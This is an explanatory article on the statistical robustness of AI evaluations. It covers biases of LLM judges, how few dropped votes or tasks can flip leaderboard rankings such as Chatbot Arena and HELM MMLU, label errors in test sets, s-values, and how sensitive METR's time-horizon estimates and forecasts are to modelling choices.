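$$\Pr(\text{judge picks } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(u_a - u_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

Here *u* is the quality of an answer, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, *c* is the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, and κ is its bias toward whichever answer comes first. The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose two answers are equally good, only *a* is elaborate, *c* is 0.5 and κ is zero. The judge then picks *a* 62% of the time. It would do the same if *c* were zero and *a* were better by 0.5. In general, if we add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract the same amount from *c*, every probability in the model stays the same.

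Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges. Every value of *c* fit the data equally well to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software will still print an estimate of *c*, because it adds a prior assumption about which values are likely. This amounts to assuming that elaborate answers are no better than terse ones on average and attributing any advantage they have to bias.

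The correlation between elaborateness and true quality is a natural measure of how wrong this assumption is. The conclusion that correcting for length improves the choice of the best answers held when that correlation was low and failed when it was high, with a breakdown point between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the setup. This would explain why the same correction helped on one benchmark of deliberately misleading answers and hurt on two others.

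The bias toward the first answer is different because an evaluator can show the same pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues do something similar for length by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, and the data then clearly support one value of *c*. They also suggest getting trusted quality labels for at least 10 answers and applying the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. In 6,000 trial decisions, this rule never led to applying the correction wrongly, but they estimate that the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%.

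Rewriting works for length and formatting, which can change while the content stays the same. Rewriting is much harder to use for a judge's preference for its own output, because nobody knows exactly which features of the text cause that preference.

A better judge reduces the problem. Across 15 judges, Xu and colleagues found a strong bias toward elaborate answers in cheap models and none in the most capable ones. But other biases can persist. Yang, Hou and Yang (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, 2026) found that reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of their smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate one. If the evaluator randomizes the order, a preference for the first position mostly adds noise to a comparison. A bias toward longer answers doesn't cancel in this way when one system usually writes more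 than the other.

Using several judges helps less than one would expect. Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from the same judge and found that the errors were strongly correlated, at 0.94 or more for the Qwen3 models on one benchmark. Five votes from the smallest model gave an accuracy of 48.2%, against 46.3% for one. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors. Judges on a panel may therefore agree because they made the same mistake.

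### Putting limits on the judge's errors

When the judge's error rates are uncertain, an evaluator can restrict them to a plausible range. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, where they estimate how often a model fails from a few human labels and many judge-only grades. Their two error rates are the share of failures that the judge flags and the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. They compute a 75% interval for each error rate from the human labels, then choose the failure rate and error rates that best fit all the data, keeping each error rate within its interval.

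On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard methods. A version that treats cases separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels, which is when unrestricted estimates of the error rates are most erratic.

If the limits are wrong, the estimate can be biased. Shen and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value, and prove that the bias from a wrong value doesn't disappear as the data grow. Suppose the strict judge grades a model with a true pass rate of 65%, and the evaluator fixes the sensitivity at 0.93 when it is really 0.90. With a very large number of judge-only grades, the estimate settles near 62.8%. Which error rate matters more depends on how common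 failures are. At a failure rate of 5%, a one-point error in the rate of false alarms causes 19 times as much bias as a one-point error in the share of failures caught.

A 75% interval also misses the true value about one time in four, which is reasonable for reducing average error but too often for a bound. An evaluator who wants a bound should choose wider limits and report the most extreme scores those limits allow, rather than the best-fitting one. For example, suppose the judge passes 60% of model A's answers, and the evaluator is confident that the sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the specificity between 0.92 and 0.98. The true pass rate is highest when the sensitivity is 0.85 and the specificity is 0.98, which gives 0.58 / 0.83, or 69.9%. It is lowest when the sensitivity is 0.95 and the specificity is 0.92, which gives 59.8%. In the worst case, model A is only just below the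 threshold, and sampling error would be enough to overturn the conclusion.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit the bias without human labels. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting, and record how far the judge's scores move. They then pull all the scores toward a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that another change of the same kind has a probability of at most δ of moving the scores by more than a chosen amount τ. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted scores for four judges on a popular benchmark still correlated 61% to 99% with the original ranking.

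The guarantee covers only the answers and the kinds of change that the evaluator tested. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that it covers an unknown bias only if that bias typically affects scores no more than the measured ones do, and that it can mislead if the evaluator has missed a larger bias. For example, if formatting changes the scores a little and the judge's preference for its own output changes them a lot, measuring only the effect of formatting gives no protection against that preference.

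The guarantee also doesn't make comparisons correct, even for a measured bias. Suppose system B is really better by 2 points, but the judge adds 3 points for system A's formatting, so A leads by 1. Pulling every score halfway to the center reduces A's lead to half a point, but A is still ahead. The noise doesn't favor either system, so it can't correct this on average. The high correlation with the original ranking is therefore reassuring only if that ranking was mostly right, which someone still has to verify by checking the answers.

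### When the people who check also disagree

All of these corrections treat human grades as the truth. In medicine, experts often disagree about the right label, and their labels may depend on their working conditions. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, studied five human readers who looked for cell nuclei at 1,144 places in images of breast-cancer tissue, once without computer suggestions and once with them. The paper examines whether the readers' agreement with a separate, fixed AI system differed between the two conditions.

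Agreement with the AI was 54.7% both times. Almost 20% of the individual labels switched between agreeing and disagreeing with it, but the switches in the two directions nearly canceled.

Olayinka then tested the analysis on simulated data, where the true difference was known, using 100 datasets for each of eight scenarios. One statistical model described only how the readers varied. A second added a shared factor for how easy each nucleus was to detect, which affected both the readers and the AI. In seven scenarios, the second model's 95% intervals contained the true difference at least 96% of the time. In the eighth, the link between the readers' decisions and the AI's differed between the two conditions. Both models' estimates were off by more than 2 points on average in that scenario, and none of their intervals contained the true difference.

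This is the same problem as a judge with unequal error rates. The intervals were narrow because neither model allowed for such a difference between conditions.

A sensitivity analysis did much better. Olayinka added a link between the readers and the AI, varied its strength over 17 values fixed in advance, and took the full range of results. This range, or *envelope*, contained the true difference in 94% of the datasets in the scenario where both models had failed, and in every dataset in the other seven scenarios. The envelope isn't a formal bound, and the true difference could fall outside it if the link is stronger than the largest value tested. The envelope is also much wider than the first model's interval. On the real data, that interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to +0.1 points, while the envelope of intervals ran from −5.2 to +5.1.

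## When a ranking depends on a few votes or datasets

Even if every grade is correct, the voters or tasks behind a ranking may differ from a model's later users or tasks. A company that picks the top model on a leaderboard assumes that this difference is too small to matter. One way to measure how wrong that assumption can be before the ranking changes is to remove some of the votes or tasks. *M* is the share removed, and *M\** is the smallest share whose removal reverses the ranking.

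Suppose 100 people each compare an answer from model A with one from model B, and A wins 52 to 48. Removing 5 of A's votes puts it behind, 47 to 48, so *M\** is 5%. Removing 5 votes at random puts A behind only if all 5 were for A, which happens about 3% of the time.

With so few votes, A's lead could easily be luck. If 10,000 people vote and split 5,200 to 4,800, A's share is four standard errors above one half, so luck is no longer a good explanation. But *M\** barely changes, because removing 401 votes, or 4%, still reverses the order. With *n* votes, a lead is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96/√*n* of the total. That is about 20% of 100 votes, 2% of 10,000, and 0.2% of a million. On a large platform, a lead can therefore be statistically significant even though removing less than 1% of the votes would reverse it.

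In this worst case, every removed vote favored A. Real differences between voters and future users are rarely so selective. Suppose A wins 70% of the votes on poetry, and a company has no use for poetry. Removing the poetry votes would reverse the order only if they made up more than a tenth of the 10,000.

### Ranking many models from pairwise votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where people submit a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one. Some models face stronger opponents than others, so the site can't rank them by counting wins. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model *i* a score θ<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

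$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The software picks the scores that make the observed votes most likely. Only differences between scores matter, so it can fix one model's score at any value. Chatbot Arena counts each tie as one win and one loss, and counts every other vote twice.

The scores can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A beats C with odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, the scores imply that A beats B with odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. A vote can therefore change the order of A and B even if it involves only one of them.

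Upsets have the most effect, because a vote's pull on the scores is proportional to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the model's predicted probability of a win. If A had a 95% chance of beating C and lost, the difference is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

### Finding the votes that matter

Nobody can try every possible removal. As MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* points out, there are more than 10<sup>194</sup> ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use a shortcut, which they adapted from the method of *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. To check whether the top model keeps its place, they do the following:

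1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Pair the leader with each rival, starting with the closest.
3. Estimate how much the gap between the two scores would change without each vote. Votes on other models count too. The estimate comes from the slope of the gap as the vote's weight changes, so there is no need to refit the model for each vote.
4. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, up to a chosen share of the data.
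5. Remove those votes, refit the model, and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, move on to the next rival.

In the 52-to-48 contest, the gap between the scores is ln(52/48), or 0.080. The slope implies that each vote removed from A reduces the gap by 1/52, or 0.019, so removing five should bring it to −0.016. Refitting gives ln(47/48), or −0.021, so the estimate is slightly off but correctly predicts the reversal.

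Anyone can confirm a reported reversal by refitting the ranking without the listed votes, but a report that no reversal exists is not certain, because the search can miss one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which statisticians call *masking*. For example, a line may be fitted to a cloud of points and two distant outliers that lie close together. Removing either outlier barely moves the line, because the other holds it in place, but removing both moves it a lot. A method that assesses points one at a time would therefore rate both outliers as harmless.

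The number of votes found is therefore an upper limit on *M\**, since the search may have missed a smaller set. The method is fast enough to run routinely. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, to similar platforms for images, web search and web development, and to MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions. They included professional basketball and tennis results for comparison.

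| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
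| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena votes are old, and the two models that swapped places were preview versions of GPT-4, so the result doesn't apply to the current leaderboard. Lower ranks were just as fragile. Removing three votes changed which model was fifth, and removing one changed which was tenth.

In both decisive votes, the second-placed GPT-4 version lost to a much weaker model. One person had asked how to package Python code so that others could install it, and preferred an answer that broke off partway. The other wanted ideas for C++ projects and preferred a list that mostly had little to do with C++. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it favored GPT-4's answer both times. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher on the study, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

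Even if the two votes were mistakes, it would be unfair to delete only those and declare the other model the winner, because the search covered only votes whose removal would help that model. The leader has probably lost votes to careless clicks too, and a fair cleanup would have to include a search for those.

Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on AI judges' votes, though a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers can distort the order even if the users stay the same. MT-bench was the most robust of the AI rankings with either kind of vote. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because of its expert annotators and well-designed questions. It also covers only six models, which may be further apart in strength. The basketball data support this second explanation, because basketball games have clear winners and no careless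 voters, yet 17 games out of 109,892 were enough to change the top team.

### Is this only a near-tie?

For the Chatbot Arena result, it is right to object that two almost equal models should swap places easily, and that an ordinary confidence interval would have shown they were almost equal. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Random removal of that size typically moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so the gap between the top two was only about 0.07 standard errors, far too small for a confidence interval to identify a winner.

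Removing all votes on the second-placed model widened the leader's margin, and changing the top spot then took 38 votes. With the third- to fifth-placed models also removed, it took 63 votes, or 0.1% of the original data.

Huang and colleagues also tested a ranking that allows for sampling error. They used the *bootstrap*, which draws a new set of votes at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, refits the scores, and repeats this many times to get a confidence interval for each model. A model ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, so several models can share first place. The result changes if removing votes makes a model join or leave that group. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 human votes, or 0.05% of the total, was enough.

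Webdev Arena is the most useful case because the bootstrap gave a single leader, and a change in a shared first place is only a change among near-equals. Removing 160 of the 10,501 votes (1.5%) was enough to end the leader's sole hold on first place. The true *M\** may be much lower. Removing 18 votes put another model on top by score alone, which would also end the leader's sole hold on first place if both analyses used the same votes.

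The near-tie objection doesn't cover every case, but a breakdown at 1.5% is less surprising than it sounds. In a contest between two models with 10,501 votes, a lead that is only just significant amounts to 1.9% of the votes. The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary if the same kinds of people voted again on the same kinds of prompts. On Webdev Arena they would probably choose the same leader, since removing 1% of the votes at random never changed it in 100 trials. But a developer whose users differ from these voters needs to know how different they must be before the ranking is wrong.

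*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, the abstract of an ICML keynote talk on this work, makes the same distinction. The tasks behind a ranking usually aren't a random sample of future tasks. This kind of sensitivity also doesn't disappear with more data, because it depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual observations. In the example with two models, that ratio depends only on A's share of the vote, which is why 10,000 votes gave almost the same *M\** as 100.

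A small *M\** means that removing a few particular votes would reverse the ranking. It doesn't mean that such a change is likely, and critics can object that no real group of users would lack exactly those votes. A large *M\** is more reassuring, although the search may have missed a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the ranking. *M\** doesn't account for kinds of prompts that nobody submitted, because removing votes can't add new prompts.

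### Removing whole datasets

Many leaderboards average a model's scores on several tasks instead of counting votes. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that researchers often treat the best average as proof of general superiority, and proposes checking how many tasks the lead depends on. For a benchmark with *k* tasks on which A has a better average than B, the *breakdown point* is

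$$BP(A,B) = \frac{1}{k}\,\min\{|S| : \text{A's average is no better than B's without the tasks in } S\}$$

where |*S*| is the number of tasks removed. This is *M\** with tasks in place of votes.

Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 0.3 points over ten subjects. If A leads by 0.3 in every subject, removing subjects can't reverse the order. If A leads by 12 points in law and trails by 1 point in each of the other nine, removing law reverses the order. Law is one of the ten subjects, so the breakdown point is 0.1. The average lead is the same in both cases, but a school that wants a chemistry tutor should choose A in the first case and B in the second.

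The breakdown point is easier to compute than its equivalent for votes. The evaluator sorts the tasks by A's lead on each one and removes them, largest lead first, until A's overall lead is gone. No smaller set of tasks can erase the lead, so a finding that the ranking is robust is as certain as a finding that it can be reversed.

Oh combines the breakdown point with two other tests. The *fragility rate* is the share of model pairs in which the model with the better average fails at least one of these:

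- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across tasks. (Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's *d*.)
- Its breakdown point is above 0.2.

HELM MMLU, one of the leaderboards, tests language models with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its top 20 models form 190 pairs, of which 75 were fragile, a fragility rate of 39.5%. Of the 190 pairs, 35.3% failed the breakdown test, 33.7% failed the test of win rate, and 23.2% failed the test of the lead's size. Failing the breakdown test means that removing 11 or fewer of the 57 subjects would erase the lead. The top model led the second by only 0.07 percentage points.

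On nine other leaderboards, covering areas such as speech recognition, video and forecasting, the rate ranged from 42% to 75%. Across all ten, just over half of the pairs (891 of 1,702) failed at least one test. The rate also depended on the metric. For one forecasting benchmark, it was 62% when scored by average error and 75% by average squared error, which lets a single unusual dataset dominate the result.

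Adding more tasks of the same kind may not make a ranking less fragile. When Oh used random selections of 7 to 57 subjects from HELM MMLU, the fragility rate stayed about the same. It was higher among the top 10 models than among the top 60, probably because the best models have closer scores.

The fragility rate describes a whole leaderboard, and it depends on three cutoffs that Oh doesn't claim are uniquely correct. Changing any one of them left the rate for HELM MMLU above 30%. Someone who wants to know whether A is better than B needs the breakdown point for that pair, preferably with the names of the subjects that decide it. The names help them judge whether the lead will carry over to their own use. If A's lead comes from law and medicine, that may be enough for a law firm. The analysis doesn't show how A would do on a subject outside the 57, or on harder questions within one of them.

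A ranking with a breakdown point of 0.2 also isn't 60 times as robust as one with an *M\** of 0.3% of the votes. Removing a subject discards all its questions, including those A got right and those B got right, while the vote search removes only votes that favor one side.

### How many test answers can be wrong

When the suspect items are ones with wrong answers in the answer key, their share of the test set is a natural measure of how wrong the key is. In an early study of this kind, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked crowd workers to check them.

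ImageNet is a set of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The software flagged 5,440 of its 50,000 test images. Workers rejected the labels on 2,916 of these and agreed on a better label for 1,428, which is 2.9% of the test images when the unresolved ones are excluded. Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged.

The result was very different on the 1,428 images alone. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The larger models seem to have learned and repeated the labelers' mistakes.

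Northcutt and colleagues then asked how common such images would have to be to change the overall ranking. They removed correctly labeled images at random, which raised the share of mislabeled ones, and recalculated each model's accuracy with the corrected labels. If *N* is the share of mislabeled images, a model's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = N \times (\text{accuracy on mislabeled images}) + (1-N) \times (\text{accuracy on the rest})$$

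Suppose a large model leads a small one by 2 points on correctly labeled images and trails it by 18 points on mislabeled ones. If *N* is the share of images that are mislabeled, the two models are equal when 18*N* = 2(1 − *N*), or *N* = 10%. For ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18, the order changed at 9%.

The measured error share of 2.9% counts only errors that the software flagged. When experts checked 1,000 images that it hadn't flagged, 3.2% had a clearly better label. Including errors of this kind would roughly double the share to about 6%, which is much closer to the *M\** of 9% but still below it.

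The 9% applies only to these two models and to mistakes like those in ImageNet. Mistakes that neither model has learned to repeat would mostly shrink the gap between them without reversing it. The error rate also doesn't show how either model would do on photographs of things missing from the test set.

### How far the data would have to shift

Removing data is a crude way to represent a change in users. Some kinds of prompt will become rarer and others more common, without any disappearing. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, let every observation's weight change and look for the smallest overall change that brings an estimate to zero. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. With *P*<sub>0</sub> for the distribution that produced the data and θ(*P*) for the estimate under another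 distribution *P*, the *s-value* is

$$s = \sup_{P:\ \theta(P)=0} e^{-D(P\,\|\,P_0)}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough to overturn the finding, and 0 means no reweighting of the data can overturn it.

For votes between two models, the formula for an average reduces to 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the leader's share. A 52% share gives 0.999, just below the maximum instability of 1. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a warning, though they say the right cutoff depends on how much the data are likely to shift. For pairwise votes, 0.6 is far too strict, because the leader would need at least 90% of the votes to pass.

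The same problem affects the larger rankings. Removing a share *M* of the data is a shift with *e*<sup>−*D*</sup> equal to 1 − *M*, so the s-value can't be lower than 1 − *M\**. For human votes on MT-bench, the most robust data in the first table, the s-value is at least 0.97, so every ranking in that table would get a warning. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) notes that very small shifts can usually change the sign of an estimate if any kind of shift is allowed.

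The s-value is more informative when only one variable can shift. Suppose half the votes between A and B concern coding, where A wins 60%, and half concern writing, where A wins 44%. A's overall share is again 52%. If only the mix of prompts can change, and not the win rates within each category, A loses its lead when coding falls below 37.5% of prompts. A company can compare that figure with its own usage records, which is easier than deciding whether an s-value of 0.97 is acceptable. If A had won 53% on coding and 51% on writing, the s-value for the mix would be zero, because no mix of the two would put B ahead.

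This version assumes that A's win rate on coding is the same for new users as for the people who voted, which may not hold if the company's programmers ask harder questions. Like the other magnitudes, the s-value only reweights the existing data. It can make coding prompts more common, but if nobody asked for legal advice, it can't show which model would be better at giving it.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler give an example in which a change of population actually reversed a finding. In a randomized trial in the 1970s, an American employment program raised participants' yearly earnings by an estimated $820. The estimate was sensitive to shifts in age, education and previous earnings. Other researchers had earlier selected a subset of participants with longer earnings histories. In that subset the estimated gain was $1,637, while among everyone else the program appeared to reduce earnings by $848.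 The difference between the two groups is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler took data mostly from one group and reweighted them to match the other group's average age, education and previous earnings. This brought the result closer to the estimate from the other group's own data. An AI evaluator could similarly reweight a leaderboard's votes to match the mix of topics in a company's prompts, then rank the models again.

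## When a time horizon depends on modelling choices

A time horizon compares a model with people, rather than with other models as a leaderboard does. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To turn passes and failures into a number of hours, METR has to choose the tasks, time people on them and fit a curve, and it could reasonably have done each of these differently.

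### From pass rates to hours

The estimates discussed here come from a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that contractors with an average of about five years' experience are timed as they attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement, so an expert's estimate is used instead.

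A model typically attempts each task eight times. METR assumes that its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is the same as saying that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)<sup>β</sup>. When *t* equals *h* the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, is the slope, which determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

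For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, and the following chances of success:

| Length of task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

This curve is very shallow, so the horizon is sensitive to small errors. If a lenient grader raised the model's odds of success by half at every task length, a true 50% would look like 60%, and the estimated horizon would almost double. With a β of 1.2, the same grader would raise the horizon by only 40%.

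The software picks the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 20 similar tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a single task. The confidence interval comes from a three-stage bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. The interval therefore allows for luck in which tasks METR included. It often extends a factor of two in each direction. In January 2026, for example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

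The bootstrap doesn't account for a curve of the wrong shape or for systematic errors in the human times, because every resample uses the same kind of curve and the same recorded times.

### Refitting Claude Opus 4.6

In early March 2026, METR fixed a software mistake that had been penalizing steep curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Later that month, METR published a study of other modelling choices that might affect the estimates. The study focused on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and so was closest to the upper end of the task suite.

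With no tasks over 30 hours, little constrains the curve at long task lengths, and results on very short tasks can shift it there. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, one failure counts ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure where the curve gives 50%. The fitted curve is therefore flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length. To see how much this matters, METR changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only raise the model's success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

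METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of them, which gives every model the same slope, was the best at predicting results on families left out of the fit. METR's figures imply that it puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's usual curve on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

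The choice of tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. With only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the drop mostly to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, five of which are in the suite. On four of the five, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

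The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors probably inflate the longest horizons, because many of the tasks recorded as longest will have recorded times that are too high. As a simple check, METR capped every task at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The cap doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task recorded as 6 hours.

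### Adding noise to estimate its effect

METR could not remove the noise from the recorded times, so it used a method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". The method adds more noise to the times, measures how much the horizon changes as the noise increases, and projects the trend back to zero noise.

METR first measured the existing noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and expert estimates with measured times. It then multiplied the recorded lengths by random factors. The amount of added noise is λ times the variance already present, so λ = 0 is the real data and λ = 1 has twice the original variance. METR created 200 datasets for each λ, refitted the horizon on each, and fitted the relationship

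$$\frac{\text{horizon with added noise}}{\text{original horizon}} = e^{b\lambda}$$

Setting λ to −1 removes all the noise, in theory, and multiplies the original horizon by *e*<sup>−*b*</sup>. For Opus 4.6, this gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% shorter than the original. Doubling the noise would therefore raise the horizon by about 57% on average.

The simulations varied widely around that average. Doubling the noise had no effect in some and more than doubled the horizon in others. The method also assumes that the trend continues below λ = 0, where there can be no data. Across the methods it tried, METR roughly estimates a 30% reduction in leading models' horizons, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

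Here are the results for Opus 4.6 together, with a made-up conclusion to test them against:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Above 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 h 59 min | Yes |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h | Yes |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min | Barely |
| Noise removed by SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | No |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | No |
| Private tasks only, noise removed | 5 h 20 min | No |

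METR concludes that reasonable modelling choices generally give estimates within the confidence interval, and that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty. That is fair, but the interval is very wide, and every alternative in the table gives a lower figure than the usual method. If the choices only added noise, some alternatives should have given a higher figure.

### The breakdown magnitude for a threshold

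METR's study reruns the analysis under alternatives and doesn't report a breakdown magnitude. For a conclusion about a threshold, it is easy to calculate one. The errors multiply the horizon, so the natural magnitude is a factor *F*. If the estimate is *h* and the conclusion is that the horizon is below a threshold *T*, then

$$F^* = \frac{T}{h}$$

For a conclusion that the horizon is above the threshold, the breakdown magnitude is *h*/*T*. The conclusion that Opus 4.6 has a horizon above 8 hours has a breakdown magnitude of 1.5, so it fails if the true horizon is more than a third below the estimate. Several of METR's own alternatives lower the estimate by that much. The conclusion that the horizon is below 40 hours, a working week, has a breakdown magnitude of 3.3, and every alternative in the table moves the estimate further from 40.

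To include sampling error, the evaluator can work with logarithms, where a factor becomes an amount to add:

$$\log F^* = \log\frac{T}{h} - 1.645 \times SE$$

The January estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon is 320 minutes, and the conclusion is that the horizon is below 16 hours, or 960 minutes. The ratio of 960 to 320 gives an *F\** of 3 before accounting for the standard error. The upper half of the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.42 on the log scale, which reduces *F\** to 1.5.

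How much progress a given factor represents also depends on where it falls on the time scale. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes people, and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore take a model with a 5-minute horizon most of the way to a 30-minute threshold, even though the threshold is 6 times as long. Going from 30 minutes to 3 hours, also a factor of 6, takes much more progress. An evaluator can account for this by putting the bound on the model's ability, as estimated from its results on all the tasks, and converting the bound to hours at the end.

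### Errors in a predicted date

Many people care less about one model's horizon than about when models will reach some much longer one. If horizons double every *D* months, and all of them are too high by the same factor *F*, the predicted date is too early by

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 F$$

METR found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 196 days (6.4 months) since 2019. The table shows the delay at both rates.

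| Error in every horizon | Delay if *D* is 4 months | Delay if *D* is 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| True value 40% lower (*F* = 1.67) | 3 months | 5 months |
| *F* = 2.3 | 5 months | 8 months |
| *F* = 10 | 13 months | 21 months |
| *F* = 100 | 27 months | 43 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which calculates how far horizons would move if the human times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. A factor of 100 can arise when someone applies the chart to different work. One of the original paper's main authors reports in an article for METR that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

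Suppose an evaluator starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and concludes that some model will reach 167 hours, a month of working time, within two years. That requires 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months at a four-month doubling time. The remaining 9 months allow another 2.2 doublings, so the conclusion holds despite any constant error up to a factor of 4.6.

The conclusion is much less robust to an error in the doubling time. It fails if *D* is longer than 6.3 months (24/3.8), which is slightly less than the average since 2019. An evaluator who reported only the factor of 4.6 would make the forecast look more robust than it is.

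### When the error grows with task length

The delay formula assumes every horizon is wrong by the same factor. If errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones, the doubling time is wrong too.

Suppose recorded times are right for 1-hour tasks, but tasks recorded as 16 hours really take 4. Over 16 months, the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16, doubling every four months. The true horizon rises only from 1 hour to 4, doubling every eight months. The measured trend reaches 167 hours about 13 months later. Correcting for a constant factor of 4 adds 8 months, for a total of about 21. But if the error keeps growing in the same way, the true horizon takes 43 months to reach 167 hours, because it has 5.4 doublings left at eight months each.

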